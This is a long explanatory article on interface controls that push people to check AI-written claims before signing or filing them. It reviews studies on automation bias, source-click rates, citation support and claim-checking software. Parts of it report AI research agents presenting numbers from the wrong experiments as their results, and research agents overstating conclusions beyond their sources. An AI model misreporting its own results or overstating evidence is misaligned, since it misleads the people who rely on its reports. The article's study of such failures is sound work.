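# Interface controls that make people check AI claims before acting on them

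## The problem and the four controls

Verification controls are interface features that push people to check an AI system's output before acting on it. They exist because large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent text that is mostly right, and the errors read just like the rest. Doctors use these models to draft clinical notes, and lawyers use them to draft filings. In both professions a named person signs the document and is responsible for it, and the controls are meant to ensure that somebody has checked it first.

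Suppose a hospital doctor has to sign a discharge summary, which tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen now. An AI system drafted it from the patient's notes. The draft contains 20 claims, which are statements that a reader can check individually, such as a dose, a date or a diagnosis. Eighteen are right and two are wrong. The first error is that the patient has severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, when the heart scan showed moderate narrowing. The second is that the hospital has arranged follow-up with a rheumatologist, when nobody has.

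The case is invented, but both mistakes have happened. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that called moderate aortic stenosis "severe". In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers counted 11 cases of invented outpatient follow-up, including one with rheumatology and neurology.

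An evidence gate, or open-before-accept control, keeps the "Sign" button disabled until the doctor has opened the evidence. Claims link to the notes or test results that support them, and she must open either all 20 links or only those the designer thought critical. When she clicks on the stenosis claim, the scan report opens beside the draft. The rheumatology claim has no source, so its link is missing or leads to an unrelated page.

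With a claim-level spot check, she judges a few claims individually instead of approving the whole text at once. The interface picks only four of the 20 claims, at random or by risk, and shows each next to a passage from the record. She has to press "matches" or "does not match" for each one.

A short default output changes the draft but not how she signs it. She first sees five or six lines, such as the main diagnosis, the medication changes and the follow-up plan, and the rest appears only if she asks for it. She has less to check and may check it better, but she may never read the hidden text.

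A second-source prompt is a message that asks the user to compare a claim with something independent of the claim's original source. For example, she might check a valve finding against the scan, or a drug list against the pharmacy's record. If the AI system copied "severe" from a progress note in which a colleague had mistyped it, the note would only repeat the error, and she would need the scan to find it. Evidence from 2025 suggests that another chatbot is an unreliable second source. In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash links to three papers at a time, with a claim about each, and the chatbots misjudged at least one claim in 12 to 18% of queries. The same models failed only 1 to 3% of the time when given the full text, so much of the problem was in how the chatbots fetched the papers.

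Designers call the gate and the compulsory spot check cognitive forcing functions, meaning design elements that make users think before they can proceed, although strictly a gate requires only a click.

### Verification, acceptance and citation support

Verification means checking a claim against evidence other than the AI's own assertion. Rereading the draft or asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is not verification.

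Acceptance is the act that puts AI output to use. The doctor accepts it by signing, and the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case about invented precedents, accepted it by filing a brief. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) asked resident physicians whether they would sign nine summaries written by GPT-4, a model from 2023. The physicians said they would sign three as written and five with minor changes, but would not sign the other one. This comes close to measuring acceptance, but it is easier to say you would sign a summary than to sign it, and nine summaries is a tiny sample.

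A citation supports a claim if the cited source contains that claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats sources that don't exist and sources that don't support the claim as separate failures. The difference matters for any control that relies on users opening sources, because a click exposes a dead link at once, but users have to read a real, on-topic page to find out that it doesn't contain the claim.

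### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. Human-factors researchers named it in the 1990s, in studies of pilots. It happens because the advice is usually right and checking takes time. People who do check rarely find anything wrong, so the next check seems less worthwhile.

Time limits how many sources people can check. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 physicians received AI drafts by email every morning and could use or ignore them. The physicians believed the drafts saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of at most three minutes. Opening 20 sources at ten seconds each would take 200 seconds, more than the draft saved.

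Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. Automation bias tends to produce it, but either can occur without the other. The doctor might carefully check the stenosis claim against the mistyped progress note and then sign the draft, which is overreliance without much bias. Or she might sign a flawless draft unread, which is bias without overreliance. That harms nobody that day, but it strengthens her habit of signing without checking.

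Ordinary records rarely show which of these happened. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised accounts of 100 hospital stays and edited 31.5% of the AI-written text, compared with 44.8% of the physician-written text. The paper presents this as a sign that the AI drafts were better. That may well be right, but physicians would also make fewer edits if smooth prose caused them to miss errors, and the amount of editing alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

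### From an opened source to avoided harm

An evidence gate helps the patient only if the doctor opens the source, reads it, notices the error, and changes what she signs, and that change spares the patient some harm.

Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeded. She may open the scan report and close it a second later because the button required only a click. She may read the report expecting "severe" and miss the word "moderate". She may notice the mismatch but sign anyway, assuming that a cardiologist has since revised the finding. Or she may correct the word and make no difference, because the patient's cardiologist would have relied on the scan anyway.

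Another reason a result at one step does not carry over to the next is that the control changes who takes the step. Suppose that 20 of every 100 doctors open the source when they are free to choose, and that 16 of them read it, since they opened it out of curiosity or doubt. Now a gate makes all 100 open it. The other 80 only want to get past the gate, and 8 of them read the source, which brings the number of readers to 24. Openings have risen fivefold but reading by only half, so a dashboard that counted only clicks would make the gate look more effective than it is. These figures are invented, though people do rarely open sources when nothing makes them.

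Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) make similar distinctions in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of experiments. They separate scepticism, which is recognising that an answer may need checking, from verification and from reliance, and they distinguish attempting verification from succeeding at it. A user can doubt an answer and rely on it anyway, or reject it without finding anything wrong with it. Of the 18 studies in their table, only six examine verification, while nearly all measure reliance. In most of this literature, researchers therefore infer whether users checked an answer from whether they relied on it.

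People can disagree even about whether correcting an error prevents harm. In the Stanford pilot, one physician rated a summary as likely to cause moderate harm. It recorded that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that a nine-day course was already complete and that the oral drug was there to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers decided that the summary posed no risk. In their view, a doctor who fixed that entry would have caught an error and improved the record without preventing any harm.

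### Why rejecting everything is not better judgement

A control can also look good by making people suspicious of everything. The catch rate, the share of wrong claims that the user detects before acceptance, rewards this. Discrimination does not. It is the gap between how often people accept correct output and how often they accept wrong output:

discrimination = share of correct claims accepted − share of wrong claims accepted

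For the 20-claim summary, counting a claim as accepted if it is still there when the doctor signs, and as caught if she has removed or corrected it:

| What the doctor does | Correct claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Catch rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 18 of 18 | 2 of 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Strikes out everything | 0 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Strikes out half at random (average result) | 9 of 18 | 1 of 2 | 50% | 0 |
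| Reads the scan, corrects the stenosis claim, strikes out one correct claim by mistake | 17 of 18 | 1 of 2 | 50% | 44 points |

The last two doctors have the same catch rate, but only one of them can tell a right claim from a wrong one. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study that found something like the other doctor's blanket distrust. An intervention focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements.

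Rejecting every AI draft wastes work when most drafts are usable. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Two blinded clinicians read each summary, and both trusted it in 85.3% of cases when an AI had written it and in 95.5% when a physician had.

A stricter-sounding rule, deleting every statement with no source in the record, also works badly. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split physician-written summaries of 200 admissions into 33,522 facts and found support in the earlier notes for only 18.8% of them. The rest may come from decisions made on the day of discharge, conversations with the patient, or the doctor's own synthesis. For drafts by two older open models, the supported share was about 64%. Lack of support is therefore a reason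 to check a statement, but a poor reason to delete it.

### How often AI answers lack support

The published rates differ widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran the same 1,000 prompts through a model from each company. They split answers that used web search into single claims and had AI judges compare each claim with the pages the system had found. Human annotators agreed with the judges 93% of the time. Upwards of 15 to 20% of claims had no support in any page, cited or not. Invented citations were rare, at 1 to 2%, though *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* gives 3 to 13% for made-up web addresses. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a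 further 14 to 53% of claims rested on pages that the system retrieved but never cited, so a user who opened every citation would not find the evidence for them.

Results are worse when the test is whether the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on writing research reports with citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. An AI judge scored the citations and failed them when it was uncertain as well as when the page contradicted the claim, so the lower figures may be somewhat too low.

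Newer models still overstate. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, checked whether each main conclusion in long research reports was stronger than the cited documents allow. Across four sets of questions, an AI judge found material overstatement in about 25 to 27% of conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 45 to 54% from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% from Google's Gemini Deep Research. A reader who opens only one source would often miss the overstatement, because that source may well support the conclusion while another cited source limits it.

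Some headline figures count the documents that contain an error instead of the claims that are wrong. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI-written conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical treatments, and found at least one unsupported fact in 94 to 100% of the AI-written conclusions. The doctor's summary has an error rate of 10% by claim but 100% by document, because a single wrong claim is enough to count the whole document as wrong.

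It is also a bad draft by clinical standards. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues evaluated 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found that 1.47% contained a hallucination, meaning content with no basis in the source. At that rate, about one in four 20-sentence drafts would contain at least one hallucination, if the errors occur independently. In the Stanford pilot, physicians reported hallucinations in 2 of 100 summaries and inaccuracies in 20.

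They reported omissions in 25%, and an omission leaves no claim to check. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites feedback on 147 AI chart summaries, in which physicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. In the paper's own test on 25 admissions, a detector proposed facts that Gemini 2.5 Pro's drafts had left out, and two clinicians reviewed the proposals. The drafts averaged 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions confirmed by at least one clinician.

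## What people do when checking is optional

A control is useful only if it makes people check more than they otherwise would. How much they check without one depends on what counts as checking, but they rarely open cited sources.

### Clicks on sources in Google searches

Since 2024, Google has put an AI Overview, a short AI-written answer with links to sources, at the top of many results pages. Researchers at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, studied the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). These adults made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. They clicked on a source cited in the overview on 1% of their visits to those pages.

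They also clicked less on ordinary search results, doing so on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an overview and 16% without. Both differences remained when the researchers controlled for the wording of the query and for each person's habits. In some of that 8%, people may have been checking the AI's answer against another page, which can be a better check than opening a source the AI picked.

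The records have several gaps, most of which would make the 1% too low. The researchers looked only at the next thing each person did, so they missed anyone who searched again and then went back to open a source. They counted clicks on only the first three sources. They also had to collect the results pages again in April, and the overview they saved may have cited different sources from the one the person saw. Even if the true rate were five times as high, people would have opened no cited source in 95% of visits.

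A browsing log also doesn't record whether people read the page they opened, whether the AI's answer was right, or whether anything depended on it. Google rejected the findings when Pew first published them, telling The Register that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" (The Deep Dive, 2025). The survey firm Ipsos had recruited the panel by postal address to make it representative of US adults, which answers part of that complaint. But people who agree to install tracking software may search differently from people who refuse.

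### Clicks when the task is to judge accuracy

Most people who use Google want an answer and aren't particularly interested in checking it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 undergraduates a reason to check by asking them to put questions to nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and judge whether the answers were accurate. The researchers did not mention the references, so the students were free to ignore them.

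In a study of nine chatbots, researchers recorded how often students clicked on a reference and how often they hovered over one, which opens a preview in most of the systems. Both rates stayed below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students were still satisfied with the answers, mostly rating them above 4 out of 5.

The main text doesn't say whether these rates are shares of references or shares of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if students clicked on 12% of references, they opened about one source per answer, which is a respectable amount of checking. If they clicked on at least one reference in 12% of answers, they opened no sources for the other 88%. The researchers describe the engagement as rare.

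The study also tracked only the mouse. A student who read a source's name without pointing at it, or who already knew the answer to a question such as why leaves change colour in autumn, would look the same as one who didn't care. And we can't learn much about doctors or lawyers from 12 students with nothing to lose from a wrong judgement.

### What users write back to chatbots

Chat logs cover far more people, but they record a different behaviour. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had posted publicly, and WildChat, a collection that ChatGPT users had agreed to release. In 368,644 of the pairs, which the paper calls qualifying pairs, the answer contained something checkable and the user responded to it.

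Of the qualifying answers, 31.9% used attribution language (phrases like "research suggests" that appeal to an outside authority), but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a human coder who checked about 20 of the flagged answers found such language in only two thirds of them. Adjusting for that rate lowers the figure to about 21%, which is still 16 times the share with a web address.

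The second figure probably understates how often users had a source they could open, because saved transcripts lose links. Perplexity, a search chatbot, put references inside its answers when Ouyang and Narechania tested it, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the logs contain a web address. So chatbots often appeal to authorities without naming a source in the saved text, but the logs can't establish that 99% of users had nothing to click on.

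Biswas and Lin then had a language model label each reply. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", and "challenging" meant disputing or correcting the answer. Together they made up 28.7% of qualifying replies. The only coder agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels, but with only 81% of the "accepting" labels, which covered everyone who simply carried on. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

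The 28.7% figure is not a verification rate, because it includes users who only asked the chatbot whether it was sure. A user who writes that the official notice gives a different date may have looked at the notice, but the log doesn't record source clicks or activity in other tabs. Someone who checked the answer elsewhere, found it correct and moved on counts as accepting it. The analysis also leaves out every answer that got no reply, including any that a user pasted straight into a document, which is the kind of acceptance that matters most for verification controls.

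The logs are more useful for showing how unevenly people question answers. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, more than 70% of those replies contained a check or challenge. That tenth included 14.0% of conversations about technical problems and 5.2% of conversations about writing. This may be because people find out quickly when code doesn't run, whereas an invented fact in an essay causes no immediate trouble.

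### Why people check, and why they don't

People say they check AI claims much more often than the click data suggest. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, and 67.3% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it.

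These answers don't strictly contradict the 1%, since people can check without clicking a cited source and may be more careful with a chatbot than with a search engine. But some of them are hard to believe. Ryser and colleagues found respondents who claimed to verify everything and also admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Self-reports are more useful for learning why people check than how often they do.

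People most often cite the stakes as their reason for checking. A quarter of the respondents in Ryser and colleagues' survey said that whether they checked depended on what would happen if the answer were wrong, and one gave university essays as an example of something worth checking. In Pyae's survey, 68.0% said they always verify factual content, but only 47.7% said the same of work-related output.

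Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for tasks they had already planned to do. The participants talked through what they were doing and weren't told beforehand that the study was about verification. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other research. Waiting is a sensible way to save effort if the check eventually happens, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that it may never happen. A gate at the point of acceptance would at least stop people from forgetting.

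People also weigh the time a check takes against what they expect to gain from it. Six participants noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw that a summary named GPT-4 where the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that can read images, and decided the two were effectively the same. She did check where the paper's data came from, because she needed to know that. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment in which people could follow links or search the web before answering, one participant skipped the check because the AI tool seemed to "summarize all key information". But the participant couldn't know what the tool had left out without opening the sources.

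The academics often checked an answer when it clashed with something they knew. When they had no such knowledge, some became more cautious, but others saw no reason for suspicion. Several accepted summaries of papers that were new to them, while checking parts of summaries of papers they had read. One participant met an unfamiliar research method and said, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful". When checking is optional, the people least able to spot an error by themselves may also be the least likely to look for one.

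Even people who wanted to check sometimes couldn't find the evidence. One academic asked a chatbot for sources three times and received invented references, along with the same two links repeatedly. Two others followed links to missing or wrong pages. Another searched a paper for "mind perception theory", found nothing, and succeeded only after dropping the word "theory". Other participants' searches failed because the chatbot had paraphrased the source. Some references seemed from their titles to fit the question perfectly but were about something else.

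AI answers may be least likely to cite sources when people most need to check them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 cited no source. Overviews were less likely to cite a source when the question was longer, more complex or riskier. If that holds more widely, people who make a point of checking when the stakes are high will more often find no source to check.

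Thinking aloud captures decisions that people notice themselves making, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that most quick decisions not to check went unspoken. Habit and inattention are therefore probably more common than the academics' stated reasons suggest. The paper also reports that nobody using Gemini used its double-check feature, though it lists only two Gemini users.

### Does trust stop people from checking?

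Pyae found no sign that people who trust a chatbot more check it less, although much of the research on automation assumes they do. He asked 153 respondents how far they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked before acting. The correlation was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), where −1 would mean that trust and checking always move in opposite directions.

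Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, more like proofreading than an expression of doubt. One respondent said they usually trusted the chatbot when it was given the necessary data, but always checked the response. People can trust a source and still check its work as a matter of routine.

But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The survey measured each attitude with a single question, and most respondents were students. Five people gave the same answer to all ten scaled questions, which suggests that they weren't reading them. Answers like these raise the correlation, because somebody who ticks 5 for everything appears to have both high trust and high verification. When Pyae removed these five people, the correlation fell to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That is still not statistically significant, but it is consistent with a weak negative relationship. Pyae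 claims only to have ruled out a moderate or strong one.

An experiment that looked at what people did suggests the opposite. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people's existing trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor measured of whether they verified, and those with high trust were less inclined to check against outside sources. When they did check, they were more favourable towards using other AI systems. Visani Scozzi and colleagues saw something similar within one session, when a participant who had been getting inaccurate quotations checked one, found it genuine, and accepted the next two without checking.

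Yet in *The Decision to Verify*, participants' own tendency to check mattered more than trust did. Some people checked and others didn't, whatever the situation. This fits the academics, nine of whom said they didn't trust language models but still didn't check everything. Trust probably does reduce checking, but whether someone has the habit of checking matters more. If so, a warning that only makes users more suspicious will do little for those without the habit.

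*The Decision to Verify* also found that people who knew more about chatbots did not check more often. But they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found when they checked.

### Is it sensible not to click?

People have no reason to open a source when they ask Google how long to boil an egg, or when they half remember a date and recognise it in the answer. On this view, a click rate of 1% shows that people are using their time well.

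People surely skip some sources because checking isn't worth the effort, and we can't tell from Pew's records how often, because they don't measure how much each answer mattered. But if this were the full explanation, opening a cited source would have been worthwhile on only one visit in a hundred. Counting every click on an ordinary result as a check raises that to about nine in a hundred, and many of those clicks must have had other purposes. AI Overviews also appeared more often for longer queries and for questions, so these searches were not mainly people typing the name of a website they wanted to visit.

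In a field experiment, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension, which removed AI Overviews from Google for a randomly chosen group, and followed everyone's browsing for two weeks. They report in ProMarket, an online economics publication, that the overviews cut clicks on unpaid links to other websites by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. Because chance decided who saw the overviews, the experiment rules out one version of the objection, that overviews appear on easy questions, which would get few clicks anyway.

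So people would have opened more pages if the AI answer hadn't been there. But they would have opened them to find an answer rather than to check one, so the experiment doesn't show that overviews displaced any verification. It does rule out the claim that these searches would have had few clicks anyway. Someone could still defend the searchers by arguing that a person who has a good answer may stop looking.

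In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them, usually because the page didn't contain the information. An unsupported claim may still be true, and this rate is tolerable when the question is how to cook an egg, but not when it is what dose of a drug to take. They also found that a source's quality had little to do with whether it supported the claim, so people need to open the cited page even when they recognise the website as reputable.

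If people skipped only the checks that don't matter, they should check much more when the answer matters. They say they do, but the behavioural evidence is thin and mixed. In Pew's data, overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results slightly less for longer queries. This might mean that people took harder questions more seriously, but query length is a crude guide to importance. The academics were strict about sources when searching for literature and lax when looking for ideas, which fits the objection. But the students whose whole task was to judge accuracy still didn't check most references, and some people in *The Decision to Verify* never checked, whatever the context, so they weren't weighing up each question.

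The objection therefore explains much, perhaps most, of the 1% figure, but it doesn't justify all the missing checks. It also makes 1% a poor baseline for the doctor with the discharge summary. She might open far more sources unprompted than somebody searching at home, because her patient could be harmed and she has to sign the summary. None of these studies observed anyone in her position, so a trial of an evidence gate would need its own control group of doctors working without one.

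## How the controls are built and what they can catch

Before an interface can ask the doctor to check a claim, software has to split the draft into claims, find a passage in the patient's record for each one, score how well the two match, and choose which claims to show her. It then stops her from signing until she has dealt with those claims, and logs what she did. A failure at any of these steps can hide an error from her, however carefully she reads the claims she is shown.

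### Splitting the draft into claims

Clinical notes are full of fragments, so splitting them by sentence doesn't always produce claims that can be checked. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks hospital summaries against the patient's record, and tested it on summaries for 100 patients. When they split doctors' own summaries into sentences, 19.8% of the pieces couldn't be marked true or false because they were vague, incomplete, or were instructions or questions. When a language model rewrote the text as short factual statements, that share fell to 0.4%. Across the whole collection, the rewriting produced about 2.2 times as many statements as splitting by sentence, so there was more to check.

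If a claim contains several facts, some of them can go unchecked. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model tended to mark a compound claim as supported when the evidence covered only part of it. For example, a sentence that gives a drug, a dose and a duration might pass when the record confirms only the drug and the dose.

But splitting text into very small claims can hide an error. One AI-written summary in *VeriFact* said a patient was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, when staff had done it for procedures. If the software had made one claim about the shock and another about the tube, both could have passed, and the false link between them would have been lost. Chung and colleagues' system kept the statement whole and flagged it.

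Short claims also lose their context. "Stop it after five days" is useless by itself if the previous sentence named the drug. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes tools that restore this context, and others that set aside text nobody can verify, such as hypothetical examples. Splitting claims more finely is therefore not always better. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved results when each part of a claim had its own evidence and the judgements on the parts were reliable. With coarse evidence and unreliable judgements, it made no difference or made results worse.

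### Finding a passage

Even when an AI system quotes its sources, an evidence gate needs to look up the quotations, or it will sometimes show the user invented evidence. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer 67 veterinary questions and quote the research articles they relied on. Of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 93% matched the source word for word, compared with 42% of those from Mistral Small 4. Most of the mismatches were differences in formatting or fair paraphrases, but Mistral Small fabricated all or part of more than 14% of its excerpts.

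The software can't always retrieve the source. In *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) tried to retrieve 412 cited scientific papers and obtained the abstract for 94.9% of them but the full text for only 80.8%. An abstract often leaves out the detail that a claim depends on, so a user who opens one may learn only that the paper is on the right subject.

In a hospital, the full record is available, but it is hard to pick the right part of it. *VeriFact* breaks the record into short facts too, and retrieves those closest to the claim in meaning and wording. For the false claim of severe stenosis, it could easily retrieve the mistyped progress note, which uses the same words as the claim. The scan report, which has "moderate", is a slightly worse match. Chung and colleagues treat what is in the record as true, although their system gives the judging model the type of note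 each fact came from.

The search should find nothing for the invented rheumatology appointment. But it may return a note suggesting that the patient might benefit from seeing a rheumatologist, and then someone has to notice that the note doesn't show an appointment was made.

If the search finds no evidence, an evidence gate has nothing for the doctor to open. *VeriFact* labels these claims "Not Addressed", separate from "Not Supported". A gate could ask the doctor to confirm such a claim from her own knowledge. Blocking the claim would be too strict, because Dua and colleagues found support in earlier notes for less than a fifth of the facts in physicians' own summaries.

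### Scoring the match

The simplest automatic check is whether a number in the claim appears anywhere in the source. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond fabrication* that this check hardly works. They studied papers by AI research agents, which run experiments and write up the results. The agents' files were public, so the researchers could look for the experiment behind each number.

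Of 256 numbers labelled by hand, 211 were real results and the rest were mostly settings. Of the 211, 158 came from the experiment that the paper described and 53 did not. In 47 of those 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one agent had reported a standard deviation as if it were an average error. A check that searched for the number anywhere in the files therefore passed 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The medical equivalent is a dose of 40 mg that appears in the record, but for another drug.

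Their own checker also uses the context around each number. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number and scores each one by how many words it shares with the text around that number in the paper. It then repeats the search with decoys, which are slightly altered numbers such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the claim only if the real number scores above a fixed threshold and higher than every decoy. One paper reported 0.1000 as a result, and that value occurred 24 times in the agent's files. The checker did not certify the claim because the best match was a configuration setting.

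Precision is the share of certified claims that have support, and recall is the share of supported claims that the checker certifies. The checker certified 85 claims, 78 of which had support, so its precision was 92% (95% confidence interval 84 to 97%). Its recall was only about a third.

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the three best-matching entries for each claim and asked it whether they supported the claim. It recognised 95% of the supported claims but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the stricter checker. All 19 contained real numbers taken from the wrong place. Both methods accepted 52 of the claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, and 51 of those had support.

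Because the checker certifies only a third of supported claims, a claim without a certificate is probably still supported. In the two samples, human annotators found support for 57% and 72% of the uncertified claims, so an interface that marked all of them as false would be wrong more often than right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore recommend using the checker to certify what it can and a language model to sort the rest for human review.

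Clinical text is harder to judge than numbers in files, even for people. In *VeriFact*, the system agreed with a consensus of clinicians on up to 92.7% of statements, and clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of the short statements taken from AI-written summaries. But they agreed on only 34.0% of those short statements that at least one clinician had marked "Not Supported". Selecting statements that way guarantees some disagreement, but 34% is still very low. The high overall figures come mostly from claims that are plainly right, so they are weak evidence of how well doctors or software identify the wrong ones.

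The choice of judging model also matters. Sadeghi and colleagues gave models a claim and an abstract and asked whether the abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't settle it. GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the supported claims, which in a verification control would waste the doctor's time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 34% of the unsettled claims supported, which would hide errors from her. A judge may also miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the draft.

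### Choosing which claims to show

The doctor won't open 20 sources for every summary, so the software has to choose which checks to require. It can choose them by risk, at random, or based on her behavior.

Choosing by risk takes account of how much harm a claim would do if it were wrong. In *VetScore*, a model gives each claim a harm score from 1, for no clinical consequence, to 5, for direct harm to the patient, without considering whether the claim is true. A separate step decides whether the quoted excerpts support it. The final score for a passage is

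supported share of harm = 1 − (sum of w^2.426 over unsupported claims) ÷ (sum of w^2.426 over all claims)

where w is a claim's harm score. Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent so that claims scoring 5 carry half the total weight when all five scores are equally common. One unsupported claim with a score of 5 then counts about 50 times as much as one with a score of 1, so a doubtful dose outweighs dozens of doubtful remarks about when somebody published a study.

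This puts the doctor's time where it matters most, provided that the matching step worked. The stenosis claim would get a high harm score, but a list of harmful and unsupported claims would leave it out because the mistyped note appears to support it. Adding a few random claims to the list would help, because every error would then have some chance of reaching her.

### Triggers based on behaviour

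Software can also wait for signs that the user isn't reading. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who worked with a chatbot on three tasks. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and, for two of the tasks, measured overreliance by how many of those errors ended up in people's work.

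In a trip-planning task, high overreliance was linked to copying and pasting five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs without editing, while low overreliance was linked to doing so one to three times a minute, sometimes followed by edits. People with low overreliance also tended to read the task carefully before starting. In a quiz, nine people who relied heavily on the chatbot hesitated and asked it follow-up questions, then accepted its answer anyway.

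Liu and colleagues suggest using these patterns to trigger checks. If someone pastes repeatedly, the interface could highlight the names and numbers in the pasted text and look for evidence. If someone skims, it could break the text into sentences and ask the user to check each one quickly before inserting it. These ideas are attractive because careful users would rarely see a prompt. But Liu and colleagues did not test any of them, and they say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

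The link between copying and overreliance may also be partly an artefact of how overreliance was measured, because pasting whole paragraphs almost automatically carries the planted errors into the answer. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, which gave everybody a reason to hurry.

Copying would also be the wrong signal for the doctor, because the draft is already in the record and she only has to sign it. Signing speed would be a better trigger. Nobody reads a 300-word summary in ten seconds, so signing that fast is good evidence that she hasn't read it. If she takes five minutes, that is only weak evidence that she has read it, since she may have been on the phone.

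### Holding back acceptance and logging it

The gate is simple, but the designer has to decide what counts as opening the evidence. A click doesn't show that the doctor read anything, and a minimum display time only makes her wait. A question such as "Does the scan show moderate or severe narrowing?" does require reading, but the software would need the right answer to mark hers. If it could reliably find that answer, it could have corrected the draft.

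A gate that locks a button until the user opens the evidence has to lock again when the text changes. Otherwise, a user could open the evidence for one dose and sign for another. The gate also controls only its own button, so a lawyer who copies a paragraph from a research tool into a word processor can file it in court without reaching the tool's gate.

A useful log records the exact wording of the claim, the passage on screen, the user's answer and the time, but it can't record attention. Liu and colleagues counted more than three seconds without input as idleness, a measure that can't distinguish someone studying a scan report from someone looking away.

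### Errors that leave nothing to open

These controls check only the claims in the draft, so they can't catch omissions. Suppose the draft correctly states that the patient stopped her blood thinner before a biopsy but omits the instruction to restart it the next day. The software finds the matching note, the doctor opens it and confirms the claim, and the patient still goes home without the drug.

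*The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate label for claims like this, where the evidence supports the wording but an omitted condition or fact invalidates the claim. Its proposed method scores evidence against the full claim instead of its fragments, but this does not solve the problem.

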